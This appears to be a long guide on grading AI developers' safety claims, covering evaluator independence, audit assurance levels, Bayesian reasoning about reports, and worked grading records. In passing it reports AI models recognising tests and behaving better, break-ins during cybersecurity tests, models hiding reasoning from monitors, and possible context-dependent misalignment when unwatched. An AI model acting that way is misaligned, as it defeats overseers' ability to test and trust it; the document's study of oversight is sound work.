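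The exception was Claude Opus 5.5, a newer model. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether newer models behaved better because of improved training or because they recognized the test. Järviniemi and colleagues think that recognition may explain part of the improvement in Opus 5.5. They left OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra out of the comparison because it noticed the simulation too often for them to trust the results. Evaluation awareness can distort outside tests as well as developers' own. An assessor should therefore mark "newer models attacked less in AISI's simulations" as confirmed and "newer models are better aligned" as open.

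The AISI and Anthropic reports of October 2026 are not entirely separate sources, because the two teams studied the same transcripts, worked closely together and discussed their findings. AISI is sharing the transcripts with METR for another review, which could provide a more independent source.

### A striking claim that held up

Outside tests have also supported claims that many people would once have dismissed as marketing. Developers have said for some time that their models can complete software projects that would take a person weeks. Their evidence is usually a demonstration they chose themselves, so readers can't tell how many other projects failed.

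MirrorCode, a test developed outside the AI companies, asks a model to rebuild an existing program without seeing its source code. METR (2026) reported in June that AI agents had completed MirrorCode tasks that would take people weeks. Eight months earlier, METR had agreed with Anthropic that Opus 4 was unreliable on complex tasks needing more than tens of minutes of independent work.

This kind of test works well for checking a claim that a model has a capability. The developer did not choose the tasks, and a grader can compare the new program's behavior with the original's, so success doesn't depend on anyone's opinion. But a model rebuilding a program always has an exact target to check its work against. In Anthropic's February survey, staff said that Opus 4.6 could not manage ambiguous week-long tasks, and MirrorCode neither supports nor refutes that claim. Most jobs that take a person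 weeks are much less precisely specified than MirrorCode's tasks, so the assessor should write "confirmed for precisely specified programming".

### Four levels of assurance

"Independently audited" can mean as many different things as "tested". In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues proposed four AI Assurance Levels (AAL-1 to AAL-4) to show how much confidence an audit can justify. Audits at higher levels need more time and access, and rely less on the company's word.

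| Level | Time | Access | What it can catch | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Use of several model versions, with filters on or off; some internal information | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal; glaring gaps between policies and documents | Abilities that need harder elicitation; gaps between documents and practice; deliberate concealment |
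| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | Some access to model internals; samples of logs; incident records; staff interviews | Sloppy practice; cherry-picked results | Anything outside the samples; hidden training runs; sophisticated fraud |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | All models; any system, process or decision | Most concealment; major undisclosed training runs | Tampering with the monitoring itself; collusion among several parties |
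| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident records, hardware checks and short-notice inspections | Deliberate deception, even on a fairly small scale | Completely new methods of evasion |

Brundage and colleagues very roughly estimate that an AAL-1 audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000 and an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more. AAL-3 and AAL-4, the top two levels, could cost several million dollars a year. When they wrote, AAL-1 was the highest level anyone had reached. They thought AAL-2 could be ready by mid-2026, and that AAL-3 and AAL-4 might become possible in 2027 with enough investment. They recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for all frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies.

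METR's reviews don't fit neatly into one level. For the October 2026 review, METR used an internal document that few outsiders could see, but it ran no new tests on the models, and even AAL-1 includes testing. METR had much deeper access for its November work. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had started giving a METR team employee-like access, which looks more like AAL-2. But AAL-2 normally takes months, and METR published its assessment three weeks after the announcement.

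An assessor can use the levels to check whether an audit could have confirmed a particular claim. At AAL-1, auditors take most of the company's statements at face value. If a company tells its auditor that it has no stronger unreleased model, and the auditor repeats this in a report, the company is still the only source for the claim. Confirming it would require something like AAL-3, where auditors can account for the company's computing power and look for undisclosed training runs.

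Most audits would have had difficulty finding the gap in Anthropic's biological-weapon filters. An AAL-1 team would probably have tested the filters on a version of the model where they were working. An AAL-2 team could have found the gap by comparing the company's policy with its actual settings, but only if the team had sampled the contractors' accounts. Continuous monitoring at AAL-3 should have caught it well before eleven months had passed, if it had covered those accounts.

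## How independent the tester is

An auditor who can look at everything in a company may still leave things out of the report. Brundage and colleagues' assurance levels show how much an auditor could find, but whether the auditor publishes it depends partly on what publishing it would cost them. So an assessor has to judge the tester's motives as well as the developer's. Six questions cover most of what matters:

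1. Who chose the tester? A developer that makes its own choice can avoid anyone who has been hard on it before.
2. Who pays, in money or in anything else of value?
3. What may the tester see, and who decides?
4. Who can block the report or cut parts of it, and would readers know?
5. Can the developer end the arrangement, and what would the tester lose?
6. Is the tester's evidence its own, or did the developer supply it?

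An organization can be more independent in some of its work than in the rest. When METR measures the length of the tasks a model can handle, it uses its own tasks. OpenAI describes this sort of outside testing as open-ended work in which teams apply their own methods. But when METR reviews a risk report, most of the evidence comes from the developer.

Apollo Research argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that tests of a finished model could not have caught the problem behind the Hugging Face break-in, which arose much earlier in development. Apollo concludes that outside testers need the same access as employees. The argument is good, though Apollo has an interest in it because it wants to do this kind of testing.

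Published terms may also be incomplete. METR's six-level confidentiality policy (2026) covers funding and relationships with AI companies as well as technical secrets.

### What the agreements allow

Five arrangements from 2026 show how much the terms vary.

| Arrangement | What the testers could see | What the company could do to the report |
|---|---|---|
| METR's pilot with four companies, early 2026 | Each company's best internal models and some private information | Leave silently before approving its information, or redact that information |
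| METR's review of Anthropic's misalignment argument, October | The internal version of Anthropic's report | Veto it |
| METR's assessment of research speed at Anthropic, November | Internal data and about 15 interviews | Redact anything that was not already public |
| METR's team inside Anthropic, from October | Much of what an employee sees | Require certain redactions, but not veto the report |
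| Four testers at OpenAI, from November | Whatever falls within an agreed scope | Redact confidential information and request delays |

In the early 2026 pilot, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI had no right to approve the public report. Some earlier agreements had required METR to submit its evaluations for approval. This time the companies received a draft a week before publication, but only as notice. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* calls this a meaningful improvement but admits that the pilot "was not designed to provide robust accountability".

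Any company could have left the pilot unannounced, so readers can't tell whether a fifth company started and then dropped out. METR mentioned a redaction only if it considered the missing information highly relevant to its conclusions, and some interesting details were removed without a note. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that were "neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant", and tried not to invite comparisons between the companies.

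It's normal to leave out a claim one can't defend, but METR also said that it relies on good relationships with companies and that this had affected its judgement. One commenter on METR's summary wrote that the "evaluator needs the relationship more than the company needs the evaluation". A tester with no relationship to protect might have looked for more evidence or published the claim with a caveat. An assessor therefore shouldn't assume that METR found nothing to criticize just because the pilot report lacks criticism, or use the report to rank the four companies.

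Anthropic could have vetoed the October review of its misalignment argument but didn't, even though the review was sharply critical. That is some evidence that Anthropic tolerates criticism. It is weaker evidence that the reviewers felt free to criticize, because they wrote the review before they knew whether Anthropic would veto it.

The November assessment went deeper. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks from August 12. Most of the work therefore came before Anthropic announced employee-like access in October. METR took no payment, but Anthropic supplied free tokens, the units AI companies use to measure and sell use of their models. The team saw data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI, but Lorica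 notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) that it did not have unrestricted access to internal systems or unreleased models.

Anthropic told METR that it redacted heavily to remove confidential information that could speed up other AI developers. This is plausible, since the assessment was about how Anthropic does research faster, but outsiders would need the redacted evidence to check METR's conclusions.

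METR kept the right to disclose whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether the findings depended on the redacted material. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers of the November assessment therefore know roughly what is missing, while readers of the pilot report know only about the gaps METR thought worth mentioning. An assessor who only counted declared redactions would wrongly conclude that the pilot report was more open.

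Liam Byrne, who chairs the House of Commons committee on business and science, wrote to Anthropic on November 27 to try to get the missing evidence. White (2026), the company's head of UK and Ireland, replied a week later that Anthropic could not provide the unredacted report or the omitted information. White accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work" and called it a trade-off that the company continues to assess. So even a parliamentary committee has to rely on METR's account of what the evidence showed.

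### Testers inside the companies

Under its October terms, Anthropic gives six METR employees close to the access a staff member has. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the company supplies their equipment and workspace and can require redactions of certain sensitive findings. But Anthropic can't veto their conclusions, according to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026).

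Anthropic says that evaluators should not hold equity in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally. METR's team meets most of this standard, but it works in Anthropic's offices on Anthropic's computers, so it does depend on the company in a practical sense. Accenture, a consulting firm that also evaluates Anthropic, fits the standard less well because it earns money by helping its clients adopt Claude. Anthropic gives its other evaluators less access and more limited publishing rights than it gives METR. An assessor should therefore check which evaluator did the work before citing "Anthropic's independent evaluators".

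In September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised testers employee-level access. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on November 16, names four testers: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Its protocols cover conflicts of interest, cooling-off periods, disputes and publication. But the access falls short of Altman's promise. MPR News' *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes the pilot as much more restrictive. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of testers and thinks OpenAI has plausibly kept a separate promise made under a White House accord, but has not kept Altman's.

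Each pilot can confirm only claims within its scope. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes six weeks of on-site work on the tests that OpenAI uses to look for deception, manipulation and reward hacking (getting a high score without doing the task as intended). A good report from Transluce would support claims about those tests, but not claims about OpenAI's security.

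Apollo has a wider task and more time. It will have six people at OpenAI for four months, according to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). They will examine whether training rewards models for subverting human control, whether tests can bring out such behavior, whether it happens when staff use the models, and whether anyone reading a model's reasoning could detect it. Apollo has already worked with OpenAI on training meant to prevent scheming, so it may judge methods it helped develop or test.

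Apollo also secured the right to explain publicly the conditions and limits of its work. This right is very useful to an assessor because if a tester can write "OpenAI did not let us see the training data", readers can discount the findings, even if the tester can't change the restriction.

### The case against METR

In September, Amodei compared embedded evaluators such as METR to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) answered "No" and gave several reasons.

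The most serious threat to METR's independence is social. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research center, Constellation, with some of those employees. Gyges argues that accountants with comparable ties to a client would probably have to withdraw from an audit. For example, auditors normally can't audit people they have lived with or dated, and their managers shouldn't have that kind of history with the client's managers either.

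METR also has only about 35 employees, while Anthropic has thousands. Gyges thinks few of METR's employees work directly on evaluating models. The November assessment came later but illustrates the problem. Two and a half people worked on it for eleven weeks, which is about half a year of one person's time.

METR refuses cash from AI companies but accepts tokens, which are their main product. Gyges says a tester that accepts something worth millions of dollars is not independent, even if it never resells it. METR is also indirectly linked to Anthropic through Coefficient Giving, a large funder of AI safety work whose main donors are investors in Anthropic. Coefficient's former chief executive, Holden Karnofsky, now works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Daniela Amodei. Coefficient funded the organization from which METR split off. METR later received $10 million from a Coefficient-funded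 program at the RAND Corporation, a research institute. Gyges suspects that Coefficient always meant the money for METR, but concedes that this is impossible to prove.

Gyges's last objection is that Anthropic can withdraw METR's access whenever it likes, whereas a bank can't dismiss its regulator. METR's staff know that Anthropic has this power.

METR's policies partly protect its independence. It has not accepted funding from AI companies, and it can't take donations made or directed by employees of frontier AI companies. A small part of its income comes from a contract with the European AI Office. METR acknowledges using significant free tokens, but it has received access and tokens from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon, so losing one company's goodwill would not end its work. It could also afford to buy some tokens, since its *Updates* lists about $71 million in funding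 commitments over six months. If the RAND grant was part of that total, it made up about a seventh.

METR's record is better evidence of its independence than its policies are. In May, it publicly criticized Anthropic's use of its staff survey. In March, a METR employee spent three weeks attacking some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents and found several new weaknesses. A tester that mainly wanted to please Anthropic would probably have kept quieter.

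Gyges could reply that METR has still accepted all of Anthropic's main conclusions about risk. A friendly reviewer might criticize the arguments, which does the company little harm, and endorse the conclusions, which are what most people remember. But an unbiased reviewer would have done the same if the risks were low. The record therefore can't show which kind of reviewer METR is until METR reviews a conclusion that later proves wrong.

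Much of the disagreement is about what METR is for. Gyges is right that METR can't check Anthropic as a regulator checks a bank, because it has no power to make the company do anything. But an assessor only needs a source that is more likely to make a statement if it is true than if it is false, and METR can be such a source without the power to stop a release. Its small staff is also less of a problem if it states clearly what it examined.

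The social ties and the revocable access matter more to an assessor, because both could make METR slower to reach or publish an unwelcome conclusion. The assessor should give METR's criticism of Anthropic more weight than its agreement, because METR risks friendships and future access when it criticizes, and its agreement may partly reflect a reluctance to disagree. Gyges also suggests that METR hire an accounting firm to review its conflicts of interest publicly.

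### Auditors in Gujarat

A field experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat shows how much a tester's incentives can matter. Many industrial plants there had to get a yearly pollution audit from a private auditor, whom the plant chose and paid. An auditor who reported high readings could expect to lose the client.

Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, studied 473 plants over two years. They left about half of the plants under the old system. For the others, they changed several things at once:

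- They assigned an auditor to each plant at random.
- They paid the auditors a fixed fee from a central fund, enough to cover the cost of taking proper measurements.
- They sent independent teams to measure the pollution again at a random selection of plants.
- In the second year, they paid auditors more for accurate reports.

The old system's reports were largely worthless. Its auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particles in the air, when the true figure was 59%. Even if every plant they reported had really exceeded the limit, they had cleared at least 52 of every 59 plants that did, or 88%. A clean report was therefore at most about 1.1 times as likely for a plant within the limit as for one over it (1 / 0.88). Someone who started with the true average, a 41% chance that a plant was within the limit, should have become only 44% sure after reading a clean report.

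Under the old system, auditors falsely reported that a plant was within the limit in about 29% of all pollution readings. The new rules cut these false reports by about 80%, to roughly 6%. Some auditors worked under both systems at the same time and reported more honestly under the new one, so the improvement did not come simply from hiring more honest people. The plants with the new audits also reduced their pollution.

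The researchers changed everything at once, so the experiment can't separate the effect of random assignment from the effects of pay and repeat measurements. METR doesn't accept fees, so it avoids one of the pressures Gujarat's auditors faced. But Anthropic and OpenAI still choose their testers, and a tester who needs access may fear losing it as much as an auditor fears losing a fee.

The comparison works best for claims that someone can measure again. A second team can put a probe in a chimney or repeat a coding test, but it can't check a judgment such as "the risk is low" by repeating a measurement. An assessor can copy part of the Gujarat design by choosing a few of a tester's scores at random and asking another organization to repeat those tests. Testers who expect this have a reason to be careful with all their scores.

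### When the tester is a government

A government tester does not need a developer's money, but governments have interests of their own. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is part of the Department of Commerce, which promotes American industry. When the department renamed the center in June 2025, it made protecting American technology from burdensome foreign regulation part of the center's mission. The White House's AI Action Plan, published the next month, called for CAISI to study whether Chinese models repeat Chinese Communist Party talking points.

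That September, CAISI compared three models from the Chinese company DeepSeek with four American ones. The best American model did better on almost every test. With a common jailbreak, a trick for getting past a model's refusals, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. CAISI also found that one American model cost 35% less than DeepSeek's best for similar performance. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the results showed why relying on foreign AI was dangerous.

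Critics considered the evaluation political. Eric Hartford, who develops open models, argued that CAISI had found no spyware or hidden back door and had presented weak safety training as a threat to national security. CAISI also tested for Chinese political narratives but not for American ones. Its cost comparison used only one American model, so it doesn't show that American models are generally cheaper.

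These criticisms weaken some of CAISI's claims more than others. Anyone can download the DeepSeek models and repeat the public tests, so a badly wrong score would be easy to expose. DeepSeek's own later statements also support the finding that it was behind. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* notes that when DeepSeek released V4, it put the model three to six months behind the leading models. An assessor can accept most of the scores, treat the choice of tests with more caution, and give little weight to the claim that foreign AI is dangerous, which goes well beyond what the tests measured.

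The opposite problem can arise when a government tests its own country's companies or relies on companies for access. The UK's AI Security Institute usually needs a developer's cooperation to see a model before release. White's letter describes the institute's work with Anthropic as a partnership that the company values. An institute that needs this cooperation has some of METR's reasons to stay on good terms with developers, even though taxpayers fund it.

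### Testers who repeat the developer, and reports that nobody sees

An assessor can put rough numbers on these problems. Suppose the developer's own statement has left the assessor 88% sure of a claim, as calculated earlier, and a tester then confirms the claim. If this tester confirms 90% of true claims and 20% of false ones, the likelihood ratio is 4.5 and the assessor's belief rises to 97%.

Now suppose that in half of its cases the tester just repeats what the developer said, so it confirms the claim whether or not it is true. Overall, it now confirms 95% of true claims (the average of 90% and 100%) and 60% of false ones (the average of 20% and 100%). The ratio falls to about 1.6.

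Suppose the developer hires three honest testers whose mistakes are independent, and publishes only favorable reports. If the claim is false and each tester has an 80% chance of catching it, the chance that all three do is only 51% (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8). So the developer can get a favorable report 49% of the time.

| Situation | Favorable report if true | Favorable report if false | Ratio | Belief after |
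|---|---|---|---|---|
| One tester does its own work | 90% | 20% | 4.5 | 97% |
| The tester repeats the developer in half of cases | 95% | 60% | 1.6 | 92% |
| Three testers, one favorable report published | 99.9% | 49% | 2.0 | 94% |

Readers' belief in the claim should fall to about 35% if the hidden reports show that the other two testers rejected it, and rise to 99.9% if they show that both confirmed it. An assessor who receives one favorable report should therefore ask the developer how many testers it hired.

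A veto has a less obvious effect, which does its harm when no report appears. If there is only one tester and the developer would block any bad report, a favorable report is still 4.5 times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false, as long as the tester did not soften it to avoid the veto. If no report appears, and readers know that a review took place and that only a veto could have kept the report from them, its absence is eight times as likely if the claim is false (80% against 10%). Their belief in the claim should then fall from 88% to about 49%. Readers who didn't know about the review would not notice that a report was missing and would remain 88% sure.

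A public announcement before the work starts protects readers even if the tester has weak rights to publish. A company could leave METR's early 2026 pilot without anyone noticing, but Transluce and Apollo have announced their work at OpenAI and how long it should last. An assessor can note when that work should end, allow time for delays, and ask what happened if no report appears.

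## Combining the judgements into a grade

An assessor who has looked into the motive, track record, access and outside testing behind a claim may have several pages of notes about one sentence. Colleagues need a shorter summary, and one page is usually enough. They may also need it in two years, when nobody remembers why the claim seemed trustworthy.

### The record and its rules

| Line | What to write |
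|---|---|
| Claim | The exact words, the model version and the type of claim |
| Speaker and date | Who said it, where and when, and what period it covers |
| Motive | How belief would help or hurt the company |
| Track record | How the company's earlier claims of this type turned out |
| Access | What staff looked at, and whether they would have noticed if the claim were false |
| Verifiability | What an outsider could check, and with what |
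| Outside evidence | Who checked the claim, what they did and who controlled their report |
| Support (conclusions only) | Whether the company's own evidence is adequate, partial or inadequate |
| Source reliability | A to F, for this type of claim |
| Information credibility | 1 to 6 |
| What would change the grades | Particular events, and a date to look again |

The letter and number have their NATO meanings. The letter depends on how the company's earlier claims of this type turned out and whether the speaker was in a position to know. The number depends on everything specific to the statement, such as whose interest it serves, how good the test was and what outsiders found. It helps to choose the number first, because it is hard to judge a statement on its merits after grading its source.

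Five rules apply to every record:

1. Grade claims, not companies. The same company can earn a B for test scores and a D for forecasts.
2. Keep reliability and credibility apart. The assessor should be able to defend the number without mentioning the letter.
3. Grade a conclusion separately from its support. METR accepted Anthropic's February conclusion about automated research but found the evidence for it inadequate, and a record needs both facts.
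4. Reserve a 1 for independent confirmation. Someone who could have found the claim wrong must have checked it, using more than the company's word.
5. Give a 6, "cannot be judged", when the company withholds the evidence and nothing else bears on the claim.

Giving a grade of 6 to a claim from a company one respects can feel rude, but withheld text sometimes changes how a claim should be read. In its public report in August, Anthropic said that AI had sped up its research by less than twofold. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic was less sure in the private version. Its central estimate was just below 2, which it thought more likely to be too high than too low, but it also found it plausible that the true figure was above 2. METR calculated from figures in the private version that one indicator implied a speed-up of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two"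 would have been more informative than "less than two". The public sentence may well have been true, but an assessor who gave it a grade of 2, "probably true", because of Anthropic's reputation could easily have been more confident in it than Anthropic was.

If an outsider has read the withheld part and says whether the conclusion depends on it, the assessor can grade that statement as a separate claim, with the outsider as its source.

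### The attack on HAWK

On July 28, 2026, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* announced that Claude Mythos Preview had found a better attack on HAWK, a digital signature scheme. Computers use these schemes to prove that a message came from the holder of a secret key. HAWK was one of nine candidates in the third round of a competition run by NIST, the US standards institute, for signatures that would resist quantum computers.

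To steal a HAWK key, an attacker has to find a hidden transformation between two lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Daniël van Gent and Ludo Pulles had already shown that an extra symmetry in the lattice would reduce the search to a problem with about half as many dimensions. They did not have a symmetry that worked against HAWK, but Mythos Preview found one.

Anthropic published its code with the claim. The Hacker News (2026) reports that the code recovers a key for HAWK-256, a small version meant as a target for attackers, in an expected 3 hours and 42 minutes on a 96-core server. It then signs a message with the recovered key and checks the signature with NIST's reference software. Anyone who ran the code would find out the same day if the attack didn't work.

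| Line | Entry |
|---|---|
| Claim | Mythos Preview found an attack that recovers HAWK-256 keys and weakens the larger versions (capability present) |
| Speaker and date | Anthropic's researchers, in a post and a paper, July 28, 2026 |
| Motive | For: the result advertises the model |
| Track record | Good for technical results that outsiders can run |
| Access | First-hand |
| Verifiability | High, with public code and a full paper |
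| Outside evidence | HAWK's designers confirmed the attack and withdrew the scheme |
| Grades | B1 |
| What would change them | A serious error in the paper, which is now very unlikely |

The designers' response justifies the 1. Qtonic Quantum (2026) reports that a cryptographer replied within about five hours that the result checked out, and that the designers withdrew HAWK about 17 hours after the announcement. NIST's *Round 3 Additional Signatures* confirms the withdrawal. Anthropic had already sent the designers the attack in June, so they'd had at least four weeks to look for a mistake.

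HAWK's designers had strong reasons to look for a flaw in Anthropic's attack, since they had spent years on HAWK and lost their place in the competition by agreeing that the attack worked. Léo Ducas, one of the designers, says in Leiden University's *AI helps uncover weakness in cryptographic method of Leiden researchers* (2026) that three or four earlier attacks came very close. *Cryptanalysis of HAWK* (Nelson, Limbrey and colleagues, 2026) had described a more dramatic attack, which would have been fast even against large keys if four unproved mathematical assumptions held. Nelson and colleagues had to qualify this claim after outside experts responded, and HAWK stayed in the competition. The designers evidently didn't withdraw whenever someone announced a break, so their withdrawal this time is strong evidence that Anthropic's attack works.

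But they were not exactly Anthropic's opponents. Pulles, whose paper with van Gent prepared the way for the attack, is on NIST's list of HAWK's designers. Academic cryptographers also gain some respect by conceding promptly, so the withdrawal probably hurt them less than a recall hurts a company. That respect, however, is a reason to concede only if the attack is real.

Other claims in the same post, from the same source on the same day, deserve different numbers.

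| Claim | Number | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The attack halves HAWK's key strength | 1 or 2 | Depends on what "strength" means |
| The model found it in 60 hours, mostly on its own | 2 | Plausible, but only Anthropic saw the work |
| A second attack, on a weakened version of the AES cipher, is 200 to 800 times faster than earlier ones | 2 | Public paper and code for the parts, but no complete run |
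| A third attack breaks a weakened version of the LEA cipher in under an hour | 6 | Anthropic had not yet published the details |
| Claude does cryptographic research at the level of top experts | 3 | Informed people disagree |

Cryptographers usually measure strength in bits, and each extra bit doubles the attacker's work. In *HAWK-n Key Recovery Reduces to SVP in Dimension n/2 + 1*, Straznickas and Weis (2026) estimate that the attack cuts the work of breaking HAWK-512 from 2^150 operations to 2^108, and of breaking HAWK-1024 from 2^288 to 2^182. Measured in bits, those are reductions of 28% and 37%, which are less than half. The designers confirmed that the size of the hardest step roughly halves, so that part gets a 1 and the estimates of total work get a 2. Even a 28% reduction makes HAWK-512 about four trillion times easier to break, though breaking it would still take far too much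 work for anyone to try. The designers could have repaired HAWK by doubling its parameters, but then it would have been too inefficient to compete.

The AES result shows how much it helps to be able to run an attack. This one can't be run in full because it needs an impossible amount of data, so Anthropic measured the attack's components and projected the total. Two Anthropic researchers took nearly a month to become confident that the method was correct, though the model had found it in a week.

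The claim about top experts is a conclusion, and here the designers' interest points the other way. Van Gent says that only one modest step was missing, and Ducas says that finding the right direction is harder than taking the last step. Both were crediting work by van Gent, Pulles and their colleagues, so these remarks deserve less weight than the withdrawal, even though one person was involved in both. The best evidence for them is that a human reached similar results later that week. Against them, the person directing the model was not an expert in lattices, and HAWK had survived two years of expert review. AI systems have since proved much harder results, which leaves little doubt about newer models, but this record is about Mythos Preview in July.

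Another assessor might give Anthropic a C for this type of claim, or even an A. The difference doesn't matter once a claim has been confirmed, because its credibility no longer depends on who made it.

### The risk from misalignment

Anthropic claimed in August that the catastrophic risk from misalignment is low. The company doesn't define "low", so the claim as worded would get a 6. An assessor can write a more precise version, such as "there was less than a 1% chance that misalignment in these models would contribute to a catastrophe within a year", and label it as their own. If Anthropic rejects that figure, the assessor can ask for a better one.

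| Line | Entry |
|---|---|
| Claim | Catastrophic risk from misalignment in Mythos 5 and Model 2 was low (conclusion, sharpened as above) |
| Speaker and date | Anthropic's risk report, August 14, 2026, covering the period to July 15 |
| Motive | The level helps the company; the rise from "very low" hurts it |
| Track record | No such conclusion has proved false, but reviewers have often faulted the arguments |
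| Access | Better than anyone's, but models may recognize tests, and staff missed a break-in for months |
| Verifiability | Partial for Mythos 5 and almost none for Model 2 |
| Outside evidence | Reviewers from METR read the internal version and agreed, but ran no new tests |
| Support | Partial, and weakest on whether the models are aligned |
| Grades | C3 |
| What would change them | A severe hidden misalignment, tests of Model 2 by outsiders, or a much more capable model |

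A reasonable assessor could give this claim a 2 instead. The best argument for a 2 is that people who disliked Anthropic's reasoning, including Jurkovic and colleagues and Mowshowitz, still accepted its conclusion. Mowshowitz thinks "low" is the right overall rating, even though he rejects the claims that the company's list of threats is sufficient and that something would probably limit the harm from pervasive misalignment that staff had missed. He rejects the second claim because nobody would be working against a problem that nobody had noticed. Model 2 also scored only 1.5 points above Mythos 5 on Anthropic's capability index, a gap he equates to about a month of progress. If Mythos 5 wasn't capable enough to cause a catastrophe, Model 2 probably wasn't either.

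An assessor who prefers a 3 would reply that these critics are not independent confirmation, since they were all reading versions of the same report. The index may also understate Model 2. On a test of how well models could substitute for Anthropic's researchers, Model 2 scored 62.8%, against 50.3% for Mythos 5. Tests may also be unable to find the most worrying kind of misalignment. Mowshowitz points out that a model that misbehaves only in a narrow context could do so when it is confident that nobody is testing it. He also doubts that staff would notice, since they found the break-ins that happened during cybersecurity tests only after OpenAI's disclosure prompted a search.

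The 3 seems slightly better, because a claim needs to fit the other information to get a 2 on NATO's scale, and the break-ins fit badly with the idea that staff would catch serious misbehavior early. But the assessors disagree mainly about how reassuring it is that nobody has found anything worse, and further reading of the report won't settle that.

Anthropic lists four ways in which its analysis could be wrong, and an assessor can copy them into the last line of the record:

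- The models may be better at covert behavior than the company believes.
- Their abilities or tendencies may change suddenly as models grow.
- They may recognize tests more often than staff think.
- Context-dependent misalignment may be harder to find, and do more harm, than staff expect.

The outside-evidence line should leave out the review in Anthropic's report by Claude, the company's own model. According to Mowshowitz, the review includes at least one good criticism, that staff know in advance what they will measure and may end up managing the measurement. An assessor can use that criticism, but any praise in the review comes from the company's own product. A better addition would be a review commissioned by Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which has the authority to request one but had not done so for this report.

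### A briefing that leaves no documents

The third claim is hypothetical. Suppose a company invites eight officials to a briefing about an unreleased model. The company's head of safety says that the model cannot help a novice make a dangerous virus, and that it did well in the government's own evaluation. The officials see some slides but can't keep copies.

| Line | Entry |
|---|---|
| Claim | The unreleased model cannot help a novice make a dangerous virus (capability absent); wording from memory |
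| Speaker and date | Head of safety, at a closed briefing; notes written an hour later |
| Motive | For: officials may leave the company alone |
| Track record | None for private claims |
| Access | Probably good, but the speaker may not have seen the tests |
| Verifiability | None |
| Outside evidence | A government evaluation, which the assessor has not seen |
| Grades | F6 |
| What would change them | A system card, a written summary or the evaluation itself |

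The assessor doesn't know what the government evaluation measured, though it sounds like outside evidence. *OpenAI Agents' Covert Cooperation Before Cyberattacks* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that the White House has decided not to publish its framework for evaluating frontier AI. Without a copy, an assessor can't tell whether "did well" means that the model failed at dangerous tasks or that its filters worked.

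Two assessors would probably agree on the 6 and differ on the letter. One might give the company a C, because the same staff run the tests behind its public claims and its public record is fair. The other would give it an F, because the company earned that record where outsiders could expose false claims, and nobody has ever checked what it says in private. The F is more accurate for a first briefing. If the company holds several briefings, the assessor can list its claims, compare them with later system cards and eventually replace the F.

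Not everything said in the room has to get a 6. Suppose the head of safety also admits that the model sometimes hides its reasoning from monitors. This admission is mostly against the company's interest and agrees with what anonymous employees have told journalists, so it might get a 3.

The assessor can also try to get a record of what was presented. The speaker may be willing to name the test, say how many attempts the model had and confirm a one-sentence summary by email. The company could also give the officials a cryptographic hash of the slides, a short string of characters that reveals nothing about their contents. If the company later published the slides, anyone could use the hash to check that they had not been altered.

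An F6 claim can still tell an assessor what to investigate, but it shouldn't raise the confidence of a published judgement. This can happen by accident if all eight officials write separate reports of it, because a colleague who finds them a year later may think that eight sources agree.

### Common errors and their signs

When a company's reputation raises the grade of every claim, the usual sign is a page of identical grades. Being able to break a signature scheme has little to do with being able to tell whether a model is hiding something, though the HAWK result makes it tempting to credit Anthropic with both. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, describes a company that has taken bold stands at substantial cost and at other times has been deeply disappointing. Averaging these into a single grade would describe neither. An assessor can check for bias by imagining the same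 claim, with the same evidence, from the developer they trust least. If the grade changes, they were grading the company instead of the claim.

Automatic distrust of industry produces the opposite pattern. The assessor gives 4s and 5s even when nothing in the outside-evidence line contradicts the claims, or grades admissions as harshly as boasts. On NATO's scale, a 5 requires contrary information, not just suspicion. An assessor with this habit might have dismissed the HAWK claim as marketing on July 28, when the code was already available to run.

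An assessor who treats an outside reviewer's name as proof tends to write the name in the outside-evidence line without saying what the reviewer did. "METR" could mean almost anything, while "METR's reviewers read the internal report and ran no tests" shows how much the review can confirm. Jurkovic and colleagues report that Anthropic redacted nothing in their review and that they changed none of their conclusions before publication. That is a good sign of their independence, but it can't make up for the lack of tests.

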